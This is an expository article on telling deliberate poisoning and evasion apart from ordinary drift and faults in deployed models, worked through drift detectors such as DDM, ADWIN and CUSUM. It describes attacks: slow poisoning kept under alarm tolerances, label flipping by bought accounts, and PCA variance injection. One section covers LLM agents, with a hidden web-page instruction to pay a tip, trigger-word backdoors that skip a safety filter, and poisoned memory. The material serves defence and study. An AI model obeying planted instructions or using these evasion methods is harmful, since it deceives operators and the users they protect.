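# Telling deliberate manipulation from ordinary drift in deployed AI systems

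## Why a deployed system's behaviour changes

Developers fit a machine-learning model to past examples and then use it on new data, which may not resemble the old. Customers change their habits, a software update garbles a database field, or somebody discovers which phrases slip past a filter and starts using them. Operators commonly watch for such changes with a drift detector, which compares recent data or errors with earlier ones and raises an alarm when they differ enough. As Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, the alarm does not show why something changed, and engineers often have to trace the cause by hand. The paper lists poor data, software bugs, changing user behaviour and the system's own actions as causes. It does not list attackers, who make the cause harder to trace because they may have reason to make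 the change look innocent.

### One alarm, three causes

Suppose an online marketplace uses a text classifier to filter incoming reviews. Reviews classified as genuine can appear on the site, while those classified as fake wait for a moderator. The marketplace retrains the filter every week on recent reviews. Moderators supply some of the labels, and the rest come from shoppers, who can mark a review as helpful or report it. One week, a large number of reviews unlike those in the training data start to arrive, and the filter's error rate rises.

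A chart of unfamiliar words per day could look much the same in three different cases. The marketplace may have opened a new category, electric bicycles, whose buyers write about torque and battery range. An update may have broken the parser, the program that extracts plain text from the submitted form, so that words reach the filter run together or cut short. Or a seller may have paid several hundred people to praise its goods.

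The new category is an example of drift, a change over time in the data a deployed system receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that happens without anyone intending to affect the system. The broken parser is a fault, an unintended change caused by a defect in the system or in its data pipeline, the chain of programs that carries data to the model. The bought reviews are manipulation, also called an attack, which is a change someone causes deliberately to alter how the system behaves.

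Much of the literature uses "drift" more loosely. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with American, British and New Zealand agencies, counts an upstream data field's switch from miles to kilometres as drift. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in their survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, include the new tactics of payment fraudsters. Both usages make sense if the only question is whether the data have changed. They are less helpful for deciding what to do next, because an engineer can correct a change of units but cannot stop fraudsters from changing their tactics.

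When behaviour changes because of drift, the operator should update the model, a threshold or the detector's reference data to follow recent data. When the cause is a fault, the operator should repair it and reprocess or discard whatever it damaged. When the cause is manipulation, the operator should refuse the data and may also have to undo what the system has already learned from them.

| Actual cause | Team adapts | Team looks for a defect | Team refuses the data |
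|---|---|---|---|
| New product category | Right response | Engineers search working code while the filter goes on misjudging bicycle reviews | Honest buyers lose their reviews and the filter never learns the new vocabulary |
| Broken parser | The filter learns garbled text as normal, then errs again when someone mends the parser | Right response | Moderators investigate innocent customers and the parser stays broken |
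| Bought reviews | The filter learns the campaign's style as genuine | The campaign continues while engineers search working code | Right response |

Retraining on the bought reviews is probably the worst of these errors, since it leaves the marketplace with a worse filter than doing nothing would have. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe how an attacker could cause this error by injecting a false change while the real data is stable. They add that such attacks can also waste experts' time. Systems without the budget to label every item send human experts the ones that look most informative, and fake novelties look informative. The experts lose time on these even if they recognise every one as fake. But the paper also notes that a learner that treats every new distribution as corrupt can no longer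 adapt.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in the right answers

Write x for an input, here a review together with details such as the age of the account, and y for the correct answer, genuine or fake. Then p(x) describes how often each kind of review turns up, and p(y|x) gives the probability of each answer for a review of that kind. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in the review article *Learning under Concept Drift*, define drift as a change in the joint distribution of the two, which factors as

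p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x).

A change must therefore come from p(x), p(y|x), or both. Researchers call a change in p(x) alone virtual drift or covariate shift, and a change in p(y|x) real drift.

The bicycle reviews change p(x) but not what makes a review fake. Errors may still rise. Suppose the filter errs on 5% of ordinary reviews and on 25% of reviews about batteries, of which it has seen few. If battery reviews grow from 2% of the total to 20%, the overall error rate rises from 5.4% to 9%. p(y|x) would change if the marketplace used to accept reviews from people who had received the product free and now bans them. The correct label for a review that says "I got this in exchange for an honest opinion" would then change even though its text is the same.

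Even when nobody suspects an attack, the right response depends on whether the correct rule has changed or only the inputs have. In *What Changed?*, a single-author preprint testing the author's own detector, Oda (2026) ran several policies on simulated streams of 20,000 items with a change halfway through. When the correct rule changed, retraining after each alarm raised accuracy from 0.867 to 0.917 on one family of streams and from 0.604 to 0.862 on another. When only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 fresh labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. The simulations contained no faults or attackers, so the figures show only the effects of failing to retrain when the correct rule has changed and of retraining when the old model was still right.

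Knowing which factor changed does not identify the cause, because a fault and a deliberate campaign can each change both. A parser that drops the word "not" changes the inputs that reach the filter and also what they mean, since "worth the money" may now come from a review that said the opposite. A paid campaign adds reviews of a certain style, which changes p(x). If it copies the phrases of satisfied customers, those phrases become weaker evidence that a review is honest, which changes p(y|x). The operator cannot observe p(y|x) directly and has only the labels that moderators and shoppers supply, so if the shoppers belong to the campaign, the measured relation can change even when the true one has not.

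### The pace of change

Researchers usually distinguish four patterns of change over time. Sudden drift replaces one state of affairs with another at a definite moment; Khan and Sadaoui give the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on consumer behaviour as an example. In gradual drift the old and the new alternate for a while, with the new appearing more and more often, as when sellers switch one by one to a new review form. Incremental drift passes through intermediate states, the way slang does. And in recurring drift an earlier state comes back, like the flood of reviews from gift-givers every December. (Not everyone would count the last. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the word for unforeseeable change, and a predictable season is then simply part of what the model ought to have learned.)

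The two slow patterns, incremental and gradual drift, are easy to confuse. In Korycki and Krawczyk's formulas, D₀ is the old distribution, D₁ is the new one, and the weight α = (j − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁) rises evenly from 0 to 1 as item j runs from t₁ to t₂ in the stream. For incremental drift they blend the distributions into (1 − α)D₀ + αD₁. For gradual drift they draw each item from either D₀ or D₁, with D₁ becoming more likely as α grows. Taken literally, and with a uniform random draw, these describe the same stream, because sampling from a blend of two distributions amounts to picking one of them at random each time. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes them more clearly by the mechanism that generates the data. Under incremental drift a single mechanism's parameters change slightly at each step, whereas under gradual drift an old and a new mechanism coexist and every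 item comes from one or the other.

When two sources of reviews are active at once, the review filter's operator can in principle separate their output and treat each differently, which isn't possible when a single source is slowly changing. A paid review campaign running alongside reviews from ordinary customers involves two sources, so it has the statistical pattern of gradual drift.

The speed of a change supports a reasonable first guess about intent, but abrupt changes can also be drift. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise that slow change is more likely to be drift, and that abrupt, dramatic change more likely means someone is trying to compromise the model. However, the pandemic was abrupt, and so is a switch from miles to kilometres, which the same guidance lists as a cause of drift.

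### Where content gets in

A long-running system takes in content from more places than its input box. Suppose the marketplace gives its moderators an AI agent, a language model that can search, use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. The agent looks up policies and past cases in a searchable store and keeps notes on sellers from week to week. In the position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) catalogue the routes by which threats reach such applications. Their examples are invented, not recorded incidents, but they show how the routes differ.

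The most obvious way to influence a system is through its live inputs. A review affects the system's verdict on that review, but has no further effect if the system keeps nothing. Labels and user feedback have a wider effect because the system learns from them which verdicts were right. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a travel agent program learns from customer ratings which airlines to recommend. An attacker's automated accounts give it five stars whenever it picks a particular overpriced provider and one star when it picks a legitimate one, so it gradually comes to favour the overpriced provider. On the marketplace, bought accounts could similarly mark one another's reviews as helpful. For this reason, the joint guidance recommends that operators protect user feedback to the same standard as training data.

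Reviews and labels then become part of the retraining data, along with anything the marketplace buys or copies from elsewhere. Training on an item changes parameters throughout the model, so deleting the item afterwards does not remove its effect. Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who gains control of a data source used for automatic fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and adds examples that reward the agent for skipping its safety filter whenever certain trigger words appear. If nobody inspects the update before release, the released model will include this behaviour.

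A new document in a retrieval store can change a model's answer without any training, because the model consults the store while composing the answer. In one of the scenarios, a web page of product reviews contains a hidden passage which states that the user has authorised a tip to the page's creator and instructs the agent to pay it. In another, a defective pipeline accidentally refreshes a legal assistant's index with outdated case law, and the assistant begins to cite superseded authorities. This fault would look the same as a deliberate substitution to the lawyer reading the output.

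Unlike the retrieval store, an agent's memory contains much that the agent itself wrote. Zhang and colleagues describe a falsified medical record that enters a medical agent's long-term memory and later leads the agent to recommend a dangerous dose. The marketplace's assistant might read a seller's message claiming that support staff verified the account in March, and note that the account is verified without recording that the claim came from the seller.

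Lastly, someone can change the model or its standing instructions directly. An attacker with stolen credentials might publish a doctored model under the label "latest", which the system loads at its next restart, or edit the instructions in the memory of a running server. A direct change can also be legitimate, as when the vendor of a hosted model updates it and alters its behaviour without ill intent.

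### Poisoning, evasion and the spammers in between

Poisoning is manipulation through content that the system learns from, stores or retrieves. In evasion, someone crafts an input so that the system will misclassify it, but the system learns nothing from it. Spam filtering has old examples of both.

*Wild Patterns* (2017) recounts how spammers in 2005 began putting their message in images, where filters that read text could not find it, and later added random noise to the images when defenders caught up. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) cites earlier results suggesting that a cruder method, adding a fairly small number of words, could get about half of the currently blocked spam through a filter. These methods leave the filter itself unchanged.

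The attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, had the opposite effect. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports that Huang and colleagues designed messages for the filter to train on, which raised the spam score of every word in the attacker's dictionary. Other people's legitimate mail containing those words was then more likely to be marked as spam.

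Weekly retraining makes deliberate manipulation harder to distinguish from ordinary drift. If a seller buys a review that gets past the filter and no moderator corrects the error, the review enters the next training set labelled "genuine". This can happen without the seller planning it or even knowing that the filter is retrained.

Deliberate change can also be routine. *"In vivo" spam filtering* names the arms race between spammers and filters as a separate reason for concept drift. Once mail programs could discard subject lines like "MAKE MONEY FAST!", spammers wrote different ones, and they have kept adjusting since. These adjustments can be smooth and happen at the pace the joint guidance associates with drift. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) examined messages from January 2001 to July 2003 and found that the measured features of spam moved towards those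 of legitimate mail with almost no reversals, while legitimate mail barely changed.

The spammers' adjustments count as manipulation because of their intent. But if an operator excluded all the new spam from the training data, the filter would never catch up, because it needs correctly labelled examples of that spam to recognise the next messages. Similarly, in the marketplace, a bought review is useful training data if a moderator has marked it as fake, but it poisons the training set if votes from other bought accounts get it included as genuine.

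## How drift detectors raise an alarm

Some drift detectors track the system's errors, so they need correct labels, while others examine only the inputs. Each detector computes a number from the records and compares it with a limit. To compare the detectors that track errors, suppose the marketplace's review filter misclassifies 10% of its first 1,000 reviews and 21.5% of later ones.

### Tracking the error rate

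*Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM), one of the earliest and most popular detectors. DDM needs a label for every record because its only input is whether the model got each record right. After i records, it calculates the error rate so far, p_i, and the standard deviation s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i), which measures how far that rate would typically stray by chance. It stores as p_min and s_min the values of p_i and s_i when their sum was lowest. DDM issues a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min, and an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3s_min.

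For the review filter, suppose the lowest point comes at record 1,000, after 100 errors. Then p_min is 0.10, s_min is √(0.10 × 0.90/1,000) = 0.009487, and the alarm limit is 0.12846. In the next 200 reviews the filter would normally make about 20 errors. If it makes 43, the error rate since the start is 143/1,200 = 0.11917 and the standard deviation is 0.00935. Their sum, 0.12852, is just above the limit, so the alarm sounds at record 1,200, though it would not have with 42 errors.

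Those 43 errors could come from a new product line that the filter judges badly. They could also be 20 ordinary errors plus 23 correct verdicts that were counted as errors because bought accounts had labelled the reviews wrongly. In the second case the filter has not got worse, but DDM receives the same list of verdicts marked right or wrong.

After an alarm, DDM replaces the model with one trained only on the records since the warning. If the 43 errors are evenly spread, the warning comes at about record 1,090, and the new model is trained on about 110 records. If the error rate falls back before reaching the alarm limit, DDM treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

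Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets with known changes. In one, the correct classification reversed partway through, and a neural network finished with an error rate of 48.9% without DDM and 1.9% with it. A perceptron, the simplest of the three learners they tried, gained little and sometimes got slightly worse. They also used Australian electricity prices, where nobody knew whether or when drift occurred. A decision tree trained with DDM erred on 10.4% of the last day's records, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on the whole history. The 10.4% error rate equalled the best result they found by trying 134 training periods and choosing one with hindsight.

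DDM never raised an alarm on census data collected at a single point in time, which Gama and colleagues took as evidence that it resists false alarms. That is only one dataset, and Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) concluded that existing detectors rarely miss a drift but still raise many false alarms. One likely reason is that a detector like DDM repeats its comparison at every record. Random variation would seldom exceed the limit in a single comparison, but it is much more likely to do so at least once in the thousands of comparisons made over a long stream.

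DDM also reacts more slowly the longer it runs, because p_i averages over all reviews since the start. After 100,000 reviews at a 10% error rate, the alarm limit would be 0.1028, and even 200 errors in a row would not reach it. An error rate of 21.5% would have to last for nearly 1,700 reviews to trigger an alarm. A later variant, the Reactive Drift Detection Method, discards old records for this reason.

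### Adaptive windows

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, present ADWIN, a detector that keeps a window of recent values and shortens it when the older and newer parts differ enough. The values can be errors, which require labels, or an input measurement that stays within fixed bounds and needs no labels, such as the share of capital letters in a review.

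ADWIN splits the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁, and compares their means. It tries many such splits. If the means differ by more than a threshold ε at any of them, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. In its simplest form the threshold is

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), with n = n₀ + n₁ and m = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁).

The operator chooses δ, and a smaller value means fewer false alarms. The threshold falls as both parts of the window grow, so ADWIN can detect small changes given enough data. The logarithm includes n because a longer window can be split in more places, and any split might show a difference by chance.

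The Menelaus library sets δ to 0.002 by default, and its documentation describes δ as the maximum probability of a false detection. This limit applies to each step, not to the whole life of the system. The documentation also gives 0.998 as the probability of detecting real drift, but this can only hold for changes that are large compared with ε, because no test reliably detects arbitrarily small ones.

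With this δ and a split at record 1,000, the threshold for the 1,200 reviews is 0.21. The error rates before and after the split differ by only 0.115, so ADWIN would not raise an alarm where DDM did. To raise one, ADWIN would need 62 errors in the 200 reviews after the split, or about 1,400 reviews after the split with an error rate of 21.5%. A tighter threshold that accounts for the variance of the errors would require roughly half as many reviews at that rate.

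### Cumulative sums

Cumulative-sum detectors add up deviations that are individually too small to notice. The basic version, CUSUM, starts from a known normal mean μ₀ and updates a running total with each new value x:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k).

The allowance k is the deviation from the mean that the operator is willing to ignore. A value more than k above the mean increases the running total, and a lower value reduces it, though never below zero. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit h, which the statistics software company JMP calls the decision interval. A second total detects falls by tracking values more than k below the mean in the same way.

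JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends the method for small shifts and gradual drift. It measures performance by the average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm. An operator could, for example, choose h so that an unchanged filter triggers an alarm once in 10,000 reviews on average.

The Page-Hinkley test does the same without a known mean, by comparing each value with the average of the values so far. In CapyMOA, a library for learning from data streams, the default allowance is 0.005, the default limit is 50, and the test can't raise an alarm in the first 30 records. If each error counts as 1 and each correct verdict as 0, each review adds about 0.11 to the total on average just after the filter's error rate rises. The additions shrink as the running average rises toward the new error rate, so the total takes roughly 600 reviews to go from 0 to 50.

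With these settings, the same change triggers DDM after 200 reviews, Page-Hinkley after 600 and the simplest ADWIN after 1,400. The delays depend largely on how much evidence each setting requires, so DDM isn't necessarily the best of the three. Lowering Page-Hinkley's limit would make it faster but cause more false alarms.

Page-Hinkley needs labels only when the values it monitors are errors. The R function *hcp_page_hinkley*, for instance, runs on any single series of numbers without a classifier.

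### Comparing inputs without labels

Labels often arrive late or not at all, so many operators compare recent inputs with earlier ones instead. A two-sample test takes a reference sample and a recent one and estimates how often a difference at least this large would occur if both came from the same distribution.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one numerical feature at a time, such as the length of a review, between a reference sample and a new one. For every possible length, it calculates the share of reviews in each sample that are that length or shorter. Its statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. If 40% of the reference reviews have at most 60 words and 52% of the new ones do, D is at least 0.12. For samples of n and m records, the usual limit is about 1.36 × √((n + m)/nm), which D exceeds by chance 5% of the time. With 1,000 reviews in each sample the limit is 0.061,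 so a D of 0.12 raises an alarm. Someone who tests 50 features this way should expect two or three false alarms each time. The standard remedy is to divide the 5% by 50, which raises the limit to 0.087.

Testing each feature separately can miss changes in how features combine. Suppose half the reviews give five stars and contain praise, and the other half give one star and contain complaints. If the stars and the text then became unrelated, a test on either feature alone would not detect the change, because there would still be as many five-star reviews and as much praise as before.

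Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records. It relies on a kernel, a function that gives a high score to two similar records and a low score to two dissimilar ones. The squared statistic is

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

If the two distributions are the same, the statistic is zero apart from sampling noise. With a suitable kernel, any difference between them makes it positive, though a small difference may take many records to detect. To set the alarm threshold, the operator pools the two samples, repeatedly splits the pool in two at random, and recalculates the statistic for each split. The detector raises an alarm if the original value is higher than 95% of the recalculated values.

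Reconstruction error is another way to detect a change in how features combine. The operator fits a program that compresses and then restores records to the reference data. One example is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions along which the data vary most. The statistic is the average squared difference between new records and their restored copies. A common limit is three standard deviations above its average across batches of reference data.

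For example, suppose longer reviews take proportionally longer to type, with length and typing time both measured in standard deviations from their means. PCA can summarise the two with one number. From that number, it restores a review at (2, 2), which is long and slow to type, almost perfectly. A review at (2, −2) is long but took hardly any time to enter, and PCA restores it as (0, 0), with a squared error of 8. Its writer may have pasted in a seller's script, or may have drafted an honest review somewhere else.

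The method can miss changes along the directions that PCA keeps. If all reviews became three times as long and took three times as long to type, the reconstruction error would barely change. Korycki and Krawczyk also build their detector on reconstruction error, but they use a small neural network instead of PCA and add protections against poisoned records.

### Why the data may not identify the cause

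The 43 errors show in miniature why an alarm does not reveal intent. The general argument starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds of manipulation against drift once the operator has seen the data:

P(manipulation | data) / P(drift | data) = [P(data | manipulation) / P(data | drift)] × [P(manipulation) / P(drift)].

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are under manipulation than under drift. If manipulation and drift produce the same distribution of observed data, this ratio is always 1 and the odds do not change. An operator who believed that one change in 20 was manipulation should still believe that after seeing the data.

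When manipulation and drift produce data with the same distribution, no test on those data can tell them apart. A test that flags 90% of such manipulations will also flag 90% of such drifts, because its result depends only on the data. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does using a more powerful model. The same limit applies to a fault that produces the same data.

Korycki and Krawczyk observe that existing drift detectors cannot tell real drift from adversarial drift, because their designers assumed that every change comes from the source of the data. The likelihood argument is more general, since it also applies to detectors that nobody has built yet. But it makes the strong assumption that the manipulation matches drift in everything the operator observes. Matching the input to DDM is easy and takes only 23 false labels in the example. It is harder to match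 the reviews' full text, posting times and account histories, and a careless campaign will leave differences that push the likelihood ratio away from 1.

To use such differences, the operator has to assume something about attackers. For example, the operator might plausibly assume that a seller can afford only a few dozen accounts. A burst of votes from a few dozen accounts is then more likely under manipulation than under drift, but this inference fails if the seller can rent thousands. Detectors designed to separate attacks from drift depend on such assumptions.

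The alternative is evidence from outside the data, such as a record of when the marketplace launched its bicycle category or which channel the labels came through. If a piece of evidence is ten times as likely under manipulation as under drift, it raises a 5% probability of manipulation to about 34%. Engineers often need such evidence to find the cause of an alarm, even when they suspect only a fault.

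### When a detected shift does no harm

An alarm about inputs can also be correct but not worth acting on. With 100,000 reviews in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov limit falls to 0.006, so a shift of less than one percentage point in the share of short reviews is enough to trigger an alarm. The filter may classify the new mixture as accurately as the old one.

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, give a measured example. They trained a model on the Consumer Expenditure Survey, a survey of household spending in the United States, and then added random noise to the numerical features of the test data. Their drift detector raised an alarm on every batch. The model's ROC AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, went from 87.00% to 86.99%. (They describe the detector both as PCA reconstruction and as a classifier trained to tell old records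 from new, but the scores they report are those of a classifier.)

They found the opposite problem in COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants. After they altered the age and race features, accuracy for the group they treated as protected fell from 63.9% to 59.8%. That group's false-positive rate, the share of people with a negative outcome whom the model wrongly classed as positive, rose from 37.8% to 70.4%. A monitor that tracked only accuracy would have shown a modest decline.

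Zafar and colleagues propose combining several signals and calling for an audit if any one of them changes. In their results, this rule led to a call for an audit in all 22 combinations of data and model, including one where performance fell by 0.01 percentage points. They acknowledge that they focused on catching real drift and that their approach may cause alert fatigue.

Input measures can miss harm, too. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared earlier and later comments from Civil Comments, a dataset for training toxicity filters. A general measure of change in the text came to 0.0775, far below the alarm threshold of 0.30, even though the toxic comments that the filter missed grew by 1.2 percentage points as a share of all comments. When they moved a filter to a different dataset of hate speech, the missed comments grew by 13 points and the text measure still reached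 only 0.28. A lower threshold would have caught this second shift, and Xin and colleagues describe their thresholds as choices for the experiment, not universal constants. But the text measure doesn't measure how many toxic comments the filter misses, whatever the threshold.

### Monitoring the harm itself

An operator concerned with performance can test directly whether it has become unacceptable. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with few labels. It defines risk as the model's expected loss, which for a classifier can be its error rate. A shift counts as harmful when the running risk, the average since monitoring began, exceeds the risk before deployment by more than a tolerance the operator chooses. Even a complete change in the inputs doesn't count as harmful if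 the running risk stays within that tolerance.

At each step the monitor receives a few labelled records and a larger number of unlabelled ones. A second model supplies synthetic labels for the unlabelled records, which give a first estimate of the risk. Since this second model makes mistakes, the monitor also applies it to the labelled records and measures how far its estimate is off. Suppose the filter's error rate on the unlabelled reviews is 20% when measured with synthetic labels. On the labelled reviews, it is 21% with synthetic labels and 26% with the true labels. The monitor adds the 5-point difference to the 20% and estimates an error rate of 25%.

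This correction keeps the estimate right on average, even if the second model is poor. A good second model reduces the random variation in the estimate, which allows an earlier alarm. The monitor sets how much weight the synthetic labels get using only data from earlier steps, because using the current data could bias the result.

The monitor then calculates an upper bound on the original risk and a lower bound on the running risk, and raises an alarm when

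lower bound on running risk > upper bound on original risk + tolerance.

Suppose the upper bound is 11% and the tolerance is 5 points, so the detector raises an alarm only when the lower bound of the running estimate exceeds 16%. An estimate of 20% with a margin of 5 points causes no alarm, because the true value could be as low as 15%. If the estimate stays at 20% while more data reduce the margin to 3 points, the lower bound rises to 17% and the detector raises an alarm.

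The lower bound holds at all steps at once with a stated probability, unlike a limit meant for a single comparison. The operator can check after every step and still know the maximum chance of ever raising a false alarm. Most of the experiments set this maximum at 25%, which is high for a system where each alarm leads to costly retraining. In a separate test with no excess risk, the false-alarm rate stayed below a target of 15% throughout.

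The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled records per step. In an image-classification task with gradually increasing noise, the running risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a version using only the labelled records did so at about step 800. A version using no labels raised no alarm in the period tested. Zhang and colleagues also monitored a small language model that answered questions, and made the questions harder from step 200. The running risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and 530 without. Replacing a weak second model with GPT-4.1 brought the average alarm forward from step 509 to step 450.

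So the synthetic labels saved 30 or 40 steps, but the alarm still came 160 steps after the limit was crossed in one task and 220 steps after in the other. The running average also adds delay. If a filter errs on 10% of reviews for 1,000 steps and then on 30%, the running risk takes another 333 steps to rise by 5 points. The method is meant for lasting deterioration, and a short burst of errors may not raise an alarm.

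Zhang and colleagues make no assumption about why the data change, so the limit on false alarms holds for a harmless shift of any origin. Their tests included noise, harder questions, a change of subject and changing radio channels, but no attacker. The limit holds only if the few real labels are correct and come from the same distribution as the unlabelled records. In the marketplace, bought accounts that supplied those labels could trigger an alarm about a filter that works well. They could also mark the filter's mistakes as correct, which would keep the measured risk low while the true risk rises.

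## How manipulation exploits a system that adapts

Anyone who supplies data to a system that adapts can influence its behavior, but a system that doesn't learn from new data goes out of date. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) describes this dilemma for intrusion detection systems, which look for malicious network traffic. When a company installs a new application, its traffic may differ so much from the training data that the system flags it as malicious. The usual remedy is to retrain on recent traffic, but that traffic may also contain samples that an attacker has modified, and retraining on them can cause the system to miss attacks. A drift detector doesn't resolve the dilemma, because the attacker's samples may look as new as the legitimate ones, and the operator may add both to the training set as examples of normal traffic.

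### Scattered records and false concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk divide poisoning attacks on data streams into two types. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker injects separate corrupted records, such as ones with wrong labels or altered details. In concept-based poisoning, the injected records form a coherent group, as reviews from a real new product category would.

If bought accounts reported unrelated honest reviews as fake, that would be instance-based poisoning. At low rates, a filter for noise or outliers may catch such records, though this is harder when they come from many sources. Korycki and Krawczyk don't expect these records to cause a false drift alarm, but the records can weaken or exaggerate the model's response to a real change. *Online AutoML* (2026) reports a consistent result from experiments on classifiers for networks of internet-connected devices. The experiments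 used a drift detector related to DDM that tracks the distance between consecutive errors. When the researchers flipped training labels, the drift alarms did not clearly overlap with the altered records.

Concept-based poisoning requires more knowledge of the real data but is harder to filter out. If several hundred bought reviews praise a seller's garden tools in similar terms, each has close neighbours and none is an outlier. Such a group can trigger a false drift alarm or misdirect the system while it adapts to a real change. Korycki and Krawczyk suggest one difference that might help to tell attacks from real drift. Real drift should become more common as the stream goes on, whereas attacks may come in bursts and usually make up a small part of the data. That expectation fails if the attacker can increase the poisoned share slowly.

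### How false data harms adaptation

Korycki and Krawczyk name three harms. First, the system adapts to a change that never happened. When the 23 false labels in the earlier example set off DDM, the system would replace a working filter with one trained on reviews that included roughly 13 of those false labels. Second, the operator pays for the unnecessary retraining. Third, the operator may have to retrain again to recover.

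An attacker can also make it harder for a system to adapt to a real change by supplying records that contradict it. Suppose the marketplace bans reviews written in exchange for free products. Each week, moderators mark 100 such reviews as fake, while bought accounts get another 100 into the training data labeled as genuine. Because the new labels are evenly split, the filter can't learn from them whether to reject these reviews. With fewer false labels, it would still learn the new rule, but more slowly, and would keep accepting banned reviews in the meantime.

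The remaining harm is that a campaign can use up the labelling budget. If moderators can label only 200 reviews a week, the marketplace may choose the 200 that look least familiar. A campaign that submits 150 reviews even less familiar than those of electric bicycles leaves only 50 labels for the bicycle reviews, so collecting enough of those labels takes four times as long.

Choosing unfamiliar records for inspection also creates an obstacle for the attacker. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested a malware classifier and a drift detector that sent the most unfamiliar programs, usually 500 of them, to a human analyst. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the malware harmless and the drift detector did not send it to the analyst. On one dataset, attacks using 100 to 1,000 poisoned training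 samples had average success rates of at least 87% against the classifier alone. Against both together, adding more poisoned samples sometimes lowered the success rate.

These drift detectors use a neural network that compresses and restores each program. A small network had too little capacity to keep many poisoned samples close to ordinary harmless software while still telling them apart, so it moved them further away, where they looked unfamiliar. In one setting, the average anomaly score of the crafted samples rose from 504 to 1,016 as the number of poisoned samples grew from 100 to 1,000. With a larger network on the same dataset, the score fell slightly, from 15.2 to 14.6. An operator therefore can't rely on anomaly scores to reveal excessive poisoning.

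### Slow change and the choice of reference

Slow manipulation may never trigger an alarm if the reference data follow it. Suppose shoppers cast 100,000 helpful votes a week. The marketplace compares each week's total with the previous week's and tolerates a rise of up to 2%. If bought accounts push the total up by 2% every week, then after 26 weeks it has grown by a factor of

1.02²⁶ ≈ 1.67.

The total is now about 167,000, a rise of 67%, and no alarm has gone off. If honest voting has stayed level, bought accounts now cast 40% of the votes. A tolerance of 1% would have limited the rise to 30% over the same period, but the attacker could still reach the same total by taking longer.

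A fixed reference would catch the campaign. If the marketplace kept comparing the total with the original 100,000, a 2% tolerance would trigger an alarm in the second week, and even a 30% tolerance would trigger one in week 14. But the alarm would come in the same week if the site gained honest shoppers at the same rate. It would then repeat every week until someone updated the reference, and updating it would make the higher total normal whatever its cause.

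A renewed reference limits how fast the data can change without triggering an alarm, while a fixed one limits the total change. An operator can use both, but somebody then has to investigate whenever business growth pushes the data past the fixed limit. That investigation needs other evidence, such as whether the number of paying customers has grown along with the votes.

Researchers studied this kind of slow poisoning well before the current generation of AI systems. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) examined a detector that modelled normal network traffic with principal component analysis (PCA) and flagged traffic that did not fit the model. They used measurements taken every five minutes on 54 links of Abilene, a backbone network that connected American research institutions. They assumed that the attacker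 controlled one node and wanted the detector to miss a later denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. By adding irregular traffic beforehand, the attacker could make the next model treat large variations on the attack's route as normal.

When trained on clean data, the PCA-based detector missed 4% of the attacks. After a week in which the attacker added an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links, it missed 24%. When the attacker instead increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, a total of only about 16%, the chance of escaping detection reached 50%. Keeping more directions in the PCA model did not protect the detector. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) goes on to develop a defence for this type of detector.

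### How far a limited attacker can move a detector

Experiments like these show that particular attacks work, but they cannot rule out worse ones. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) instead calculates the most any attacker could achieve against one simple detector. The detector represents each record as a point, takes the average of n earlier points as the centre of normal data, and accepts a new point if it lies within a distance r of that centre. Each accepted point shifts the centre slightly. The attacker knows the detector and all its data, and can add points but not alter existing ones. The paper measures the attacker's progress by the displacement D, which is the distance the centre has moved in the attacker's chosen direction divided by r.

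If the detector keeps all its data, then after i points from the attacker

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

If the detector starts with 1,000 points, an attacker must add at least 1,718 to move its centre by one radius and at least 19,085 to move it by three. The number needed grows exponentially with the distance because each new point moves the centre less. Honest points also have less effect over time, so the detector adapts slowly when normal behaviour really changes. Its centre has covered only half the distance after 1,000 new records and needs 19,000 to cover 95% of it.

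A detector that keeps only a fixed number of points can follow real changes faster, but the attacker's displacement is then

D = i/n.

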